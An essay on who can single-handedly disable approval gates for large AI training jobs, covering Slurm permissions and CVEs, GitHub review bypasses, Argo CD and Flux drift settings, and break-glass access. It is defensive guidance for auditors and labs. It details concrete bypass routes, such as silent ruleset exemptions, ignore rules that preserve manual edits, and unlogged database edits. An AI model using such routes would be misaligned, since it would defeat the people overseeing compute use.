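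The list is weak evidence against anyone who administers the underlying database, because that database holds both the list and the limits. An administrator can edit the data without going through slurmdbd, which then adds no entry, and can alter or delete earlier entries. SchedMD's setup instructions give slurmdbd's database account all rights over its database, so that account can remove entries as well as add them. Its password is in slurmdbd.conf, which root and SlurmUser on the slurmdbd server can read. Since version 25.11, a site can instead use a script that supplies temporary passwords. This prevents someone who has left the team from using an old copy of the password, but it doesn't restrict the people who run the server.

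A site can also configure slurmdbd to delete transactions after a set time, though by default it keeps them forever. It archives deleted transactions only if the site turns archiving on. The sample configuration in ManKier's copy of the manual deletes transactions after 12 months and keeps no archive. At a lab that copied the sample, an investigator could not use the transaction list to find out who had become an Operator two years earlier.

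Other records in the database can fill some of the gaps. When someone deletes a user or an account, Slurm normally keeps the entry and marks it as deleted. It removes the entry completely only if the entry was less than a day old and, according to the newest manual, no job had run under it. A temporary account used for a large training job should therefore still be visible after someone deletes it.

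However, SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* describe a feature that lets administrators change the resources recorded for a finished job, for example to add energy data that Slurm could not collect. An auditor who compared the sizes of past jobs with the approvals would therefore be relying on figures that an administrator can edit.

A copy that different people control would be better evidence. Slurmdbd has an option to log every request before processing it, with the sender's address, the authenticated user and the type of request. This log shows that a person made a change but not the new value, so a reviewer would use it together with the transaction list. It is useful against an insider only if it is also stored off the server. AWS's managed Slurm service can now send slurmdbd's logs to separate storage, and it also offers scheduler audit logs (AWS, 2026). The independence of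 these copies depends on who can delete them, and in a small team that may be the same engineers.

### CVE-2025-43904

Software errors can give people more permissions than their documented level allows. In 2025 SchedMD fixed a vulnerability (CVE-2025-43904) that let a coordinator promote a user to Administrator. In the release announcement, SchedMD's chief technology officer attributes it to a mistake in how the accounting system handled coordinators' permissions (Wickberg, 2025). Sekou Diakite of HPE reported the flaw. SchedMD told its paying customers on 23 April and released the fix to everyone on 7 May.

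The flaw affected all versions before 23.11.11, 24.05 versions before 24.05.8, and 24.11 versions before 24.11.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) dates the catalogue entry to 16 January 2026, eight months after the fix. A lab that followed the catalogue but not SchedMD's announcements could have unknowingly run a vulnerable version throughout those months. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) lists patched packages for two long-term releases, but two short-term releases reached end of support without a fix.

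The entry gives the flaw a severity of 4.2 out of 10, or medium. The non-profit MITRE set this score, assuming that an attack is difficult and does little damage to the confidentiality and integrity of data. *CVE-2025-43904*, from the Linux company SUSE, gives 7.8 on the same scale because SUSE considers the attack easy and its effects severe. SUSE's view of the effects is the better guide for an approval gate, since the promoted user could alter anything on slurmctld. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation in January 2026.

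The flaw means that a list of Administrators understated the solo set at every site that had coordinators and ran a vulnerable version. Suppose a lab had four Administrators and 25 team leads who served as coordinators. By documented role, four people could change slurmctld's settings through Slurm, but up to 29 actually could, because each coordinator could create an Administrator. If the lab had also made every user of an account a coordinator, the number might have included ordinary researchers. A count by role is accurate only if the software enforces the roles, so it should state which version the cluster was running.

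A similar flaw, CVE-2026-65140, let an Operator alter Administrators' accounts in the database, according to Wickberg's announcement of SchedMD's September 2026 security fixes. SchedMD's documentation says Operators can modify any database object, which could be read as permitting this, but the company treated it as a privilege escalation and fixed it. The intended boundary between the two levels is evidently stricter than the documentation suggests. The same release fixed unsafe queries to the accounting database, CVE-2026-65139, which Amazon Linux's *CVE-2026-65139* (2026) scores at 8.1.

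Fixing such flaws takes planning because an upgrade can interrupt work. In *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026), UC Davis' computing staff announced that no job could start if it would overlap with the restart. SchedMD may not fix older versions. The company supports each major release for 18 months, according to Jacobsen's *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (2026). Its September fixes did not cover the 24.11 series, so a site that had installed 24.11.5 to deal with the coordinator flaw had to upgrade again or rely on its Linux distribution for a patch. Debian's *CVE-2026-65140* lists a patched package based on 24.11.5 for one Debian release, but shows that an older release remained vulnerable.

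### Separation of roles in Slurm and Kubernetes

Kubernetes is better than Slurm at separating the people who make the rules from those who run the cluster, mainly because its permissions are finer. In Kubernetes, a lab can write a role that covers daily work on the queues but excludes quotas, admission rules and the right to grant access. Slurm has a fixed set of permission levels, so a person who needs to manage users across the cluster also gets control of everyone's limits and the right to appoint others.

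When a submit script enforces the approval rule, Slurm by default separates the person who manages accounts from the person who writes the rule. The script is a file on a server, and an Operator's database rights don't include permission to edit it. Kubernetes offers comparable protection only if a site sets up file-based admission rules. Slurm's separation holds only while few people have root on the servers and access to the MUNGE key. At a lab where one infrastructure team runs the servers, manages the accounts and maintains the script, neither system's defaults would keep the roles separate.

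## Configuration changes through a reviewed repository

A lab can make the members of its infrastructure team check each other's changes, even if that one team holds every right over the gate. The lab can keep the scheduler's settings as files in a repository, which stores every version. Engineers edit these files instead of changing the cluster directly, and software applies each edit once it is accepted. This practice is called GitOps, after the version-control program Git.

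OpenGitOps, an open-standards project whose founding members include Amazon, GitHub and Red Hat, defines GitOps by four principles. Configuration files must state what the system should look like. They must be stored with a complete history, in a way that prevents changes to past versions. Software agents must fetch the files automatically, and they must continuously compare the running system with the files and try to correct any difference.

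None of these principles requires review. A lab where one engineer writes a change and puts it straight into the repository still practises GitOps by this definition. To require a second person's approval, the lab has to switch on rules in the service that hosts the repository, such as GitHub, and some people can switch those rules off again.

### Proposing a higher threshold

Suppose jobs above 1,000 GPUs need approval, and an engineer wants to raise that threshold to 2,000 because mid-sized jobs keep waiting for signatures. The engineer edits the number on a branch, which is a separate version of the files, and opens a pull request asking colleagues to accept the change into the main branch. The deployment tool uses the main branch, so the cluster keeps the old threshold until the change is accepted.

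When a lab protects its main branch on GitHub, the default settings only stop people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. Required reviews and required automated checks have to be turned on separately, so an auditor who hears that a branch is protected still has to ask which of them are on.

Automated checks usually run before a colleague looks at the proposal. A check might test that the file is valid or that the new threshold stays below a fixed ceiling. Anthropic has disclosed that it uses automated review for its infrastructure code. GitHub can block the merge until the required checks pass, although it counts a check with the status "skipped" or "neutral" as passed. Anyone with write permission to the repository can set the result of any check, unless the lab accepts that result only from a particular app. Without that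 restriction, a check can catch honest mistakes but does little to stop an engineer from deliberately bypassing it.

### Approval by a code owner

A code owner is a person or team responsible for certain files in a repository. Code owners are listed in a file named CODEOWNERS, and a lab can require their approval for any change to the files they own. The lab could make the managers who approve large jobs the owners of the file that sets the approval threshold, so that the infrastructure team could not raise the threshold alone.

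One approval is enough, however many owners a file has. If the lab names a team of 30 as the owner, the engineer needs approval from only one member. If an owner who has requested changes is unavailable, anyone with write permission can dismiss the blocking review, unless the lab limits who may do this.

People with write permission can also edit the ownership file, as GitHub's *About code owners* explains. GitHub uses the version on the branch that the pull request would change, so an edit to the file has no effect until someone merges it. But if the file has no owner, any colleague with write permission can approve the edit, and the managers would lose their say over the threshold without agreeing to it. GitHub therefore advises naming an owner for the file itself.

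Ownership can also lapse by accident. The last matching line in the file takes precedence, so a later line that names a folder but no owner removes that folder's protection. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax, and it assigns no owner if the named person or team does not exist or lacks write access. If a reorganization dissolved the approvers' team, the threshold could lose its owner without anyone editing the file.

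An engineer may edit a proposal after the owner approves it, for example by changing a number from 2,000 to 20,000. GitHub can discard the earlier approval when this happens, but only if the lab turns that setting on. The lab can instead require that someone other than the last person to edit the proposal approve the latest version. Under this second option, a reviewer who edits a colleague's pull request also can't be the only one to approve the result. GitHub considers discarding old approvals safer where unapproved additions are a concern.

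### Merging without approval

By default, GitHub's branch protection rules do not apply to a repository's administrators or to anyone whose role includes permission to bypass them, so these people can change the threshold on the main branch without a pull request. A lab can apply the rules to them as well. Administrators would still belong to the solo set because they can edit the rules, but they would have to change a setting first, which a colleague might notice.

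A lab can also let specific people, teams or apps skip required pull requests by adding them to a list, as GitHub's *Managing a branch protection rule* describes. Rulesets, GitHub's alternative to branch protection rules, also have a bypass list. Since May 2026, administrators have been able to add individual users to the list on a repository's ruleset. Before that, they had to create a team or role to exempt one person (GitHub, 2026).

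How much evidence an exception leaves depends on its type. A standard bypass is a deliberate act that produces prominent audit signals. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced a second type, the exemption, which silently skips the rules. GitHub intends exemptions for trusted automation and large migrations, but administrators can give them to roles and teams as well as apps. A search for bypass events could therefore find nothing while an exempt engineer was merging changes alone. To find such people, an auditor has to read the ruleset's list of exceptions.

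GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* says that anyone with read access can view a repository's rulesets, but only administrators and people with permission to edit the rules can change or delete them. Ordinary engineers can therefore check that the review rule still exists. A lab could also use an organization-wide ruleset to move control of the rule from the repository's administrators to the organization's administrators. The organization's administrators may be fewer and work on another team, but any of them could still remove the rule.

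### From the main branch to the cluster

After the merge, a deployment tool such as Argo CD or Flux applies the new threshold. Both are open-source programs for Kubernetes. When automated updates are on, Argo CD checks for changes at least every three minutes by default, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*. In the example in Flux's *Kustomization*, Flux checks for a new version every five minutes and applies it as soon as it arrives.

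The tool needs an account on the cluster, and that account usually has far more power than changing a threshold requires. Argo CD uses a cluster-admin-level role by default. Flux's programs also run with cluster-admin, which the Flux project describes as convenient where all users are trusted. If the tool applies a repository's contents with these rights, anyone who can merge changes there without another person's approval is effectively a cluster administrator, even without an account on the cluster.

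This matters most when the tool serves several repositories. A lab might protect the scheduler's repository carefully but use the same tool to apply files from the monitoring team's dashboard repository, where changes need no review. With the tool's default rights, a file in the dashboard repository could change the gate. Argo CD and Flux both document ways to limit these rights. Argo CD has to read the whole cluster, but its write access can be limited to chosen namespaces and kinds of object. Flux can apply each team's files through a service account with fewer rights.

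Flux's defaults create another risk inside the cluster by giving Kubernetes' built-in edit and admin roles access to the objects that specify what Flux applies and from where. Unless the lab has restricted Flux, a researcher who has the edit role in a single namespace, and who would not appear on any list of administrators, may be able to control what Flux applies with its cluster-admin rights.

The people who run the deployment tool can also act alone, by pointing it at a different repository or an unprotected branch, or by suspending it so that it applies nothing new. Anyone who can run programs in the tool's namespace may also be able to use its account. When the tool applies a change, the Kubernetes audit log records the tool's account as the user, so an investigator needs the repository's history to see who proposed and approved the change.

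Reviewers may not see everything that a file will do. Flux can fill in parts of a file from ConfigMaps or Secrets on the cluster. If the file gives the threshold only as a variable name, anyone who can edit the ConfigMap that holds the number can change it without a pull request. For the gate, a lab would want the actual number in the reviewed file. By default, files can also refer to material outside the repository, which other people may control, but Flux has a setting that blocks these references.

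Deletions are less reliable than edits. If the lab removes an engineer's cluster-admin binding from the repository, Argo CD leaves the binding on the cluster by default, as a precaution against accidental deletion. The repository would then show that the engineer had lost the right while the cluster still granted it. With Flux, each site must choose whether to delete objects removed from the files.

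### Manual edits on the cluster

An engineer with cluster-admin can still change the threshold directly. Whether the change lasts depends on how the lab has set up the deployment tool.

| Tool and setting | What happens to a manual edit |
|---|---|
| Argo CD with automated updates and default settings | It stays in place, though Argo CD can report that the cluster differs from the repository; a later commit can trigger an update |
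| Argo CD with self-healing switched on | Argo CD tries to revert it, by default after five seconds |
| Flux with its normal checks | Flux reverts it at the next check, ten minutes apart in the project's example |
| Flux with an ignore rule for the setting | It stays in place, and Flux does not report it |
| Flux while suspended | It stays in place until someone resumes Flux |
| Flux, for software packaged with Helm, in "warn" mode | Flux reports it but does not correct it |
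| Flux, for software packaged with Helm, with drift detection off | It stays in place, and Flux does not look for it |

Drift detection looks for differences between the files and the cluster. Since version 2.2.0, Flux has let users configure it separately for each package in Helm, a packaging system for Kubernetes software. A lab may therefore have it on for one part of the scheduler and off for another. Big Bang, a software platform for the US military, decided to enable it by default for all its packages, partly to avoid problems from unauthorized or undocumented changes. Individual packages can opt out, and some newer ones were to start in "warn" mode until the project had fully tested them.

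Sites often have good reasons to make exceptions to drift correction. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) describes a small cluster where Flux kept raising the number of copies of a program and an automatic scaler kept lowering it. Each increase made the cluster start a new machine, which it soon shut down, and the cycle became a serious incident. Before August 2026, a site with this problem had to exempt the whole object from Flux or turn off drift correction for a whole set of files, but it can now exempt a single field.

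The new rules are narrower but easy to overlook. If an ignore rule covers the threshold, Flux keeps a manual edit to it and skips that field when comparing the files with the cluster. A rule that names no object applies to every object in the set, so one written for an automatic scaler could cover more than its author intended. Correcting the threshold in the repository may not reverse the edit, because Flux keeps the cluster's value for an ignored field. A proposal to add an ignore rule for the gate's settings therefore deserves as much scrutiny as a proposal to change the threshold.

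Promptly correcting the rule may still leave jobs running that started in the meantime. The correction also removes the difference between the cluster and the repository, so an auditor who compared them on Monday would need the Kubernetes audit log to discover that someone had changed the threshold on Saturday.

The settings in the table are themselves objects on the cluster. Anyone who can edit them can stop the tool from undoing a manual change, so any list of who controls the gate should include everyone with that access.

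### What SLSA requires and what it can prove

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for showing how software was made. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added requirements for source code (SLSA, 2025). A lab could apply these to a repository of scheduler settings. The first of the four levels requires version control. Level 2 adds a reliable history and evidence of who made each change, Level 3 requires the hosting service to enforce the organization's own rules continuously, and Level 4 requires review by two people.

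SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people, either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers, to agree to each change on a protected branch before it goes in. Their approval has to cover the final version, so an engineer could not add a higher threshold afterwards. It applies only to a particular repository and branch. The service also has to show reviewers clearly what the change would do.

Level 4 nevertheless allows a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies. SLSA requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A lab that exempts a robot from review therefore has to review changes to the robot too, or the engineer who maintains it could use it to make changes alone.

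Administrators can still change the security rules, so SLSA requires review to be continuous. If an administrator turns review off and someone adds a change while it is off, the lab has to restart its claim of continuous review from a later version. Claims also start only when the lab adopts the standard, so they don't cover an exemption that someone added the year before.

The evidence consists of attestations, which are statements that the hosting service or another authority issues about a particular version of the files. A summary attestation identifies the repository, the version and the level it meets, but need not contain the files. A lab could therefore give these summaries to an outside auditor without revealing how its cluster works. SLSA entitles only people who can already access a version to obtain its attestations, so the public can see those for a private repository only if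 the lab shares them.

An auditor would need more than the summary to confirm two-party review. The specification defines Level 4, but its list of values for a summary stops at Level 3, possibly through an oversight. A lab could add its own label, but it would also decide what the label meant. More detailed attestations can record who reviewed each change, although SLSA leaves their format to the hosting service. The summary also need not state how long a control has been in force, which SLSA lists as a possible future addition. The auditor should also ask who issues the attestations, because a lab that hosts its own repository may be vouching for itself.

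An attestation describes the repository, so it can show that two people approved a threshold of 2,000 but not that the cluster uses it. Flux reports the identifier of the version it last applied, which an auditor could compare with that of the attested version. Even if they match, someone could have manually edited an ignored field, and the cluster's administrators control the system that produces the report.

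### Whether reviewers catch a harmful change

SLSA claims that two-party review makes it harder to introduce malicious changes. This is plausible, since the author has to deceive or recruit a colleague, but neither the specification nor GitHub's manuals give a figure for how often reviewers catch such changes. The manuals explain how to require an approval, which shows that someone accepted the change but may not have understood it.

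Figures for ordinary programming errors would be a poor substitute. A threshold of 10,000 GPUs is valid configuration and will pass any test that looks only for faults. Whether it is harmful depends on what the lab meant the gate to stop. A reviewer who knows the cluster well but not the reason for the original limit might accept the higher number as a sensible way to shorten the queue. The managers who approve large jobs are better placed to object.

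A reviewer can easily see that a threshold has changed from 1,000 to 10,000, but may miss a new line in the ownership file that removes the approvers, or an ignore rule that happens to cover the threshold, especially in a pull request that alters 40 other files. A lab could make such changes easier to spot by keeping the gate's settings in a small, separate repository, where every pull request concerns the gate.

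Outsiders also can't easily tell how many labs enforce review. Researchers can inspect the rulesets of public repositories, because anyone with read access can view them, but a lab would normally keep its scheduler settings in a private repository. A low rate of required review among open-source projects would be weak evidence about a company with a large infrastructure team, because many of those projects have a single maintainer who could not get a second approval.

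### Testing the claim that every change is reviewed

A lab can truthfully tell an auditor that every change to its scheduler is reviewed only if the repository is the only route to the cluster and nobody can approve their own changes. GitHub's settings can prevent self-approval by everyone except the people who control those settings. Closing other routes to the cluster is harder, because it depends on permissions that GitHub does not manage.

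On a Kubernetes cluster, anyone with the cluster-admin role or write access to etcd can bypass the repository. File-based admission rules need a separate reviewed deployment process, because Argo CD and Flux do not normally deliver files to the control-plane servers. With Slurm, a lab can keep slurm.conf and the submit script in a repository and use a configuration tool to copy them to the server. But reviewing those files would not cover changes an Operator makes to the accounting database.

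A lab could block the ordinary ways around review by giving only the deployment tool write access to the gate's settings. Engineers would keep read access to the cluster and propose every change in the repository. The deployment tool's own configuration would then be as sensitive as the gate, so it would need the same reviewers. A review process alone is not enough, as xAI found when someone circumvented its review of changes to a chatbot's instructions.

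An auditor can test the claim against records. If the lab has configured the Kubernetes audit log to cover the gate's settings, the log should list every change made to them through the API during a given quarter. Each change should come from the deployment tool's account and correspond to a merge that a second person approved; otherwise, it bypassed the repository or the review. The log omits changes to etcd or to files on the servers, so for those the auditor would have to compare the live rules with the repository and check who could log in.

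## Emergency access for engineers on call

A lab that sends every change through a reviewed repository still needs a way to repair the cluster when the repository, the deployment tool or the API server fails. Engineers on call therefore often have break-glass access, which they can activate quickly in an emergency, normally with an alert and a later review. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes this access as a way to bypass the authorization system completely, for instance when a faulty update makes that system refuse legitimate requests.

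Whether an engineer with this right belongs to the solo set depends on how the lab has designed it.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services were unavailable or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) attributes the outage to a new monitoring service that made every machine in its hundreds of Kubernetes clusters send resource-intensive requests to the API servers. These requests used more resources in larger clusters. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before, but the problem appeared only in clusters above a certain size.

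Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 p.m., just as customers began to notice. They only had to remove the new service, but they needed the API servers to do it, and those were too overloaded to respond. The engineers tried three remedies at once: shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to the administrative interface to stop new expensive requests, and adding capacity to the API servers. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m., 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38 p.m.

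OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet have a way to guarantee access to the API servers when the rest of the cluster was overloading them. It promised break-glass mechanisms that would let engineers reach those servers "in any circumstances", but did not say who could use them, whether a second person would have to agree, or what record their use would leave.

OpenAI's promise could cover either a reserved connection for administrators or an emergency account that skips authorization. The engineers were locked out because the servers lacked capacity, and as far as OpenAI's account shows, they already had permission to remove the service. A reserved connection would have solved that problem without giving anyone new rights. An emergency account would still have to get through to the servers, and it would increase the number of people who could change the cluster's rules.

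The outage also shows how an approval system can fail along with the cluster it protects. Programs on the affected clusters needed the control plane to find one another. Stored addresses kept them working for up to 20 minutes, and then they began to fail. If OpenAI had run an approval service on one of those clusters, the service would probably have failed too, and engineers could not have used it to approve the repair.

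### Lockouts without a broken cluster

The login system can fail even when the cluster is healthy. Microsoft's guidance for Entra ID, its login and permissions service, gives the example of a mobile network outage that stops administrators from receiving sign-in codes. It also describes how a security measure can cause a lockout. Suppose a company removes all standing access, so that every administrator needs someone's approval to activate their rights, but names no approvers. The system then falls back on the active administrators as approvers, and since there are none, nobody can approve a request.

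An emergency route is of little use if it depends on whatever has failed. AWS's *SEC03-BP03 Establish emergency access process* lists this as a common mistake. AWS offers a route for disruptions of its central sign-in service that connects directly to the customer's identity provider, the system that confirms who employees are. That route works only while the identity provider does, so a lab would need another one in case the provider fails.

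### Google's production access

Google's public description of its emergency access, last updated in June 2024, covers Borg, the system that schedules jobs on its machines. Google calls access "unilateral" if a person can use it without anyone else's approval. It forbids unilateral access to its most security-critical services, even in an emergency, and it configures Borg with the same level of controls, which is its strictest.

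An engineer who may need a powerful role is normally eligible for it but doesn't hold it. To use the role, the engineer must give a business reason and get approval from another authorized person, and then typically holds it for less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an emergency in progress. Google says these grants are exceedingly rare for its most sensitive roles, though it gives no figure.

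Engineers can do much of their work without such a role by using safe proxies, which are programs that run a limited set of commands for them. Google's book gives an example policy under which an administrator can use Borg's command-line tool only after a member of a separate group of leads approves the command. Barrett and colleagues prefer this kind of approval to a broad grant because the approver can see what they are agreeing to. The difference is considerable for an approval gate, because a lead who grants six hours of administrator access, rather than approving only the command to restart the approval service, may also have allowed the engineer to raise the gate's threshold.

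Google lets engineers log in to a machine without approval only during lockouts. It keeps the keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware and logs a complete transcript of each session. It doesn't say how many people can get to the keys, but the number who could log in alone is probably small, though not zero.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes the check that most resembles an approval gate. Borg starts a job only if its code and settings have been through review. In an emergency, a developer can override the check by submitting a justification, and Google mentions no second approver. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team responsible for the service. Google's Kubernetes product has a similar override for blocked software. According to Google's *Use breakglass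 (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the audit log records every use, even if the software would have passed anyway, so an auditor can count the unnecessary uses.

This is only indirect evidence about AI training, because the check covers whether someone reviewed the code, not how many processors the job uses. Google also says that machine-learning code is developed iteratively, which makes it poorly suited to review before each deployment, and that it uses alternative controls there, which it does not describe. The research jobs that a lab would most want to restrict may therefore fall under controls that Google has published little about.

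*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes the daily practice of one Google team of site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep services running. The team uses automation where it can, then tools that guide a person through a task, then individual commands that a peer has approved. Break-glass (emergency) access is for incidents that need an immediate change when the tools cannot make it and the peer-approval system is unavailable. After each use, someone from a separate team asks the engineer why they used it. The engineers also practise the procedure regularly so that they can do it well when they need it.

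Nobody on the team had standing access that they could use alone. The team also halved its use of peer-approved manual commands in the year it began to enforce the policy. Neither fact shows how many engineers can act alone. If an engineer can get emergency access by declaring that the approval system is down, and the software does not check whether it is, that engineer can act alone at any time. Beekley and Bird do not say whether Google's software makes this check.

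### Three ways to control activation

In the simplest design, an engineer can activate emergency access alone, and someone reviews its use later. The alert and the review can reveal a change but not prevent it, so everyone who can activate this access can make a change alone, even if a list of standing permissions shows no administrators.

The review's usefulness depends on the reviewer and the log. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team go through the past week's break-glass events at its weekly meeting, because colleagues can recognize an action that makes no sense for the job, even if it is well disguised. Google uses a central team to look for outside attackers, whose actions may seem harmless to each team separately. A session recording may be poor evidence of what an insider did. Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable person can easily defeat many tools that record what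 someone types, and that even a full transcript can be hard to audit. A log of specific actions, such as a change to a named setting, is more useful.

Requiring a second person's approval before activation can prevent the change if the approver is free to refuse. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, or someone standing at their desk. Barrett and colleagues recommend letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of the approvals. Approval gates are particularly vulnerable to this pressure, because the person who wants a large job to start may be senior to everyone on call.

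A lab can also seal the credentials for an emergency account and divide them between people. AWS's *Break glass access* describes a common arrangement in which one trusted person has the password and another has the hardware key, so signing in typically takes two people. AWS recommends at least two such accounts, in case one is unavailable. Dividing the credentials prevents one person from making a change alone only if neither person can get the other's half.

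Storing emergency credentials in separate safes does not necessarily prevent one person from using them alone. Microsoft advises keeping them in fireproof safes in separate locations, but also wants several administrators to have access to them. If each safe holds everything needed to sign in, the separate locations protect against a fire, but a person with access to one safe can still act alone. The emergency accounts have permanent, very broad rights, and Microsoft advises exempting them from any login rule that could block them, so the protection comes from the safes, the alerts and the review.

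If each emergency administrator has their own account, the login record identifies them. If they share an account, AWS points out that an auditor also needs the records of the safe or password store to identify who used it. The table compares the published mechanisms and recommendations.

| Mechanism | Can one person activate it? | How long does it last? | Who gets an alert? | Who reviews it afterwards? |
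|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: temporary production role | No | Typically less than a day | Google monitors grants in real time | A security team checks each grant for the most critical services |
| Google: offline keys for lockouts | Yes | No limit given | Not stated | Not stated; full transcripts exist |
| Google: override of the code-review check | Yes, with a justification | No limit given | Central security and the service's team | Not stated; a daily check notifies the service's team of jobs that break policy |
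| Beekley and Bird: one team's break-glass access | Yes, if peer approval is unavailable | No limit given | A separate monitoring team | The same team asks for the reason |
| Microsoft: emergency accounts | Yes, if one person can get the whole credential | The rights are permanent | Other administrators, at every sign-in | A review team, after every use |
| AWS: emergency process | No, if the customer requires approval as AWS advises | Until normal login works again | Security staff, if there is no declared emergency | The customer, from its logs |

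### Jobs that outlast the emergency

None of these designs stops a job that starts while the gate is off. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends temporary credentials, which the engineer has to request again once they expire. Expiry limits what the engineer can do later, but a job that the scheduler has already accepted does not normally need the engineer's credentials. On Borg, for example, each job receives its own credentials when it starts.

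Google checks daily for running jobs that do not comply with current policy, including those that developers started with the emergency override. Google says the check notifies the service's owners so they can reduce the risk, but does not say it stops the job. A 4,000-GPU job that ran for the 24 hours between two checks would use 96,000 GPU-hours. The alert sent at the time of the override would come much sooner, but someone would still have to act on it.

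A lab could have the scheduler cancel any large job started under emergency access unless the usual managers approve it within, say, an hour.

### The cost of waiting for an approver

Engineers may object that a second approver makes outages longer. Beekley and Bird report that peer approval "takes a minute" on their team. Their estimate comes from a talk about one team at a very large company, and a small lab may have nobody else awake at 3 a.m. to approve a request.

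Having more approvers makes it more likely that an emergency request gets a quick answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has three people who can each approve a request, and that each answers within five minutes with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that none answers in that time is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so at least one answers 99.9% of the time. With two approvers the figure would be 99%, and with one it would be 90%.

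Divided credentials do worse under the same assumptions because both holders have to respond. One pair would be available 81% of the time, and two pairs, with four different holders, would be available about 96% of the time. Five minutes is also optimistic if someone has to travel to a safe. Sealed credentials therefore suit rare lockouts better than routine incidents.

These figures depend on the approvers being independent, but a shared outage can make them all unavailable at once. They may use the same login system, chat service and phone network, and the approval service may run on the cluster that has failed. Suppose one emergency in ten cuts off all the approvers, and the earlier figures hold for the other nine. The chance of an answer within five minutes then falls from 99.9% to about 90%, and adding more approvers would not raise it above 90%. An average taken on ordinary days would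 hide this problem, because engineers need emergency access most when something many people rely on has broken.

An attacker may also be able to approve their own request by taking over approvers' computers. Barrett and colleagues point out that these are usually of the same centrally managed type, so someone who can take over one may be able to take over several. They suggest having the requester confirm the request on a separate, hardened phone, in addition to the second person's approval. The second approval is still needed because an insider could confirm their own request on the phone.

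Operators can make the approvers more independent. Microsoft recommends using a different authentication method from the one administrators normally use, having a device that can connect through two networks unlikely to fail together, and testing at least every 90 days. AWS advises naming secondary approvers, passing unanswered requests up the management chain, and having a process that works outside business hours.

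Google's experience suggests that tighter control of changes can prevent some outages as well as prolong others. In *Zero Touch Prod*, Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) analysed a sample of Google's outage reports and estimated that its programme for removing direct human access could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages they considered relevant. The programme also includes automation, safety checks and limits on how fast changes spread, so the 13% can't be attributed to approvals alone. They also calculated that if each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance of at least one is below 1.4% for a team of 14 but above 75% for 1,400 people with the same access.

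The objection is weaker still for a gate that covers only training jobs. If the gate fails and holds every new large job, processors sit idle and research is delayed, but the company's products keep running. A half-hour wait for an approver is therefore acceptable. The main exception is a long training run that crashes and has to pass the gate again, but a lab could let the original approval cover restarts of the same job.

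A lab still has to decide what happens when no approver can answer. Czapiński and Wolafka would have the engineer contact the team that runs the approval service and, if necessary, submit a request to act alone, with a justification. Such a request should probably alert security staff. Google's cloud business has a similar exception. Customers can require their own approval before Google's staff access their data, but Google says its engineers can go ahead without it during an outage, and its security response team audits the access. A lab that rents its cluster should check whether any approval right in its contract also stops applying during an outage.

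If engineers on call can act alone when an outage takes down the approval service, the two-person rule no longer prevents solo changes during that outage and only makes them detectable. Anyone who can take the approval service offline can create this situation, so any count of the people able to make changes alone should include its administrators. Dividing credentials between two people and storing them offline would keep the two-person rule in force during such an outage, but repairs would take longer.

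## Counting the people who could switch a gate off

An engineer might be able to switch off an approval gate through the cluster, the servers, the repository or an emergency account, each with its own list of authorized people. To count the people who could do this alone, a lab has to combine the lists and work out who else could add themselves to one. Computer scientists studied general versions of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s.

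### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's plan for doing this safely. Most defences of the time kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could modify the operating system to suspend its security checks. An engineer who removes an approval gate poses much the same problem.

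The panel recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a program or a piece of data against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyze and test completely.

Approval gates on most clusters probably don't fully meet any of these requirements. Administrators can edit the rule, and engineers with root on the machines can start programs that never pass through the gate. The gate also relies on the scheduler, the state store and the login system, which are too large to test completely. Anderson thought GCOS III, an operating system of the time, was too large to analyse at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and Kubernetes is much larger.

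A gate can be useful without meeting this standard, but the standard helps show whom a lab has to trust. Anderson argues that if a system suspends its checks for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to be tamper-proof and testable too. By the same reasoning, the count should include the people who control a deployment tool.

Anderson also doubted the value of "tiger teams", who test a system by trying to break into it. They can reveal flaws, but a failed attack doesn't show that the system is secure, because the team may not have been skilled enough to break in. Likewise, a lab that hired testers to look for people who could act alone would learn only the minimum number of such people.

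### Two keys and two jobs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. It uses "prescript" to mean a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. An approval gate is a prescript in this sense.

Under their principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people or organizations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces for nuclear weapons. As with divided emergency credentials, the benefit depends on keeping the keys apart.

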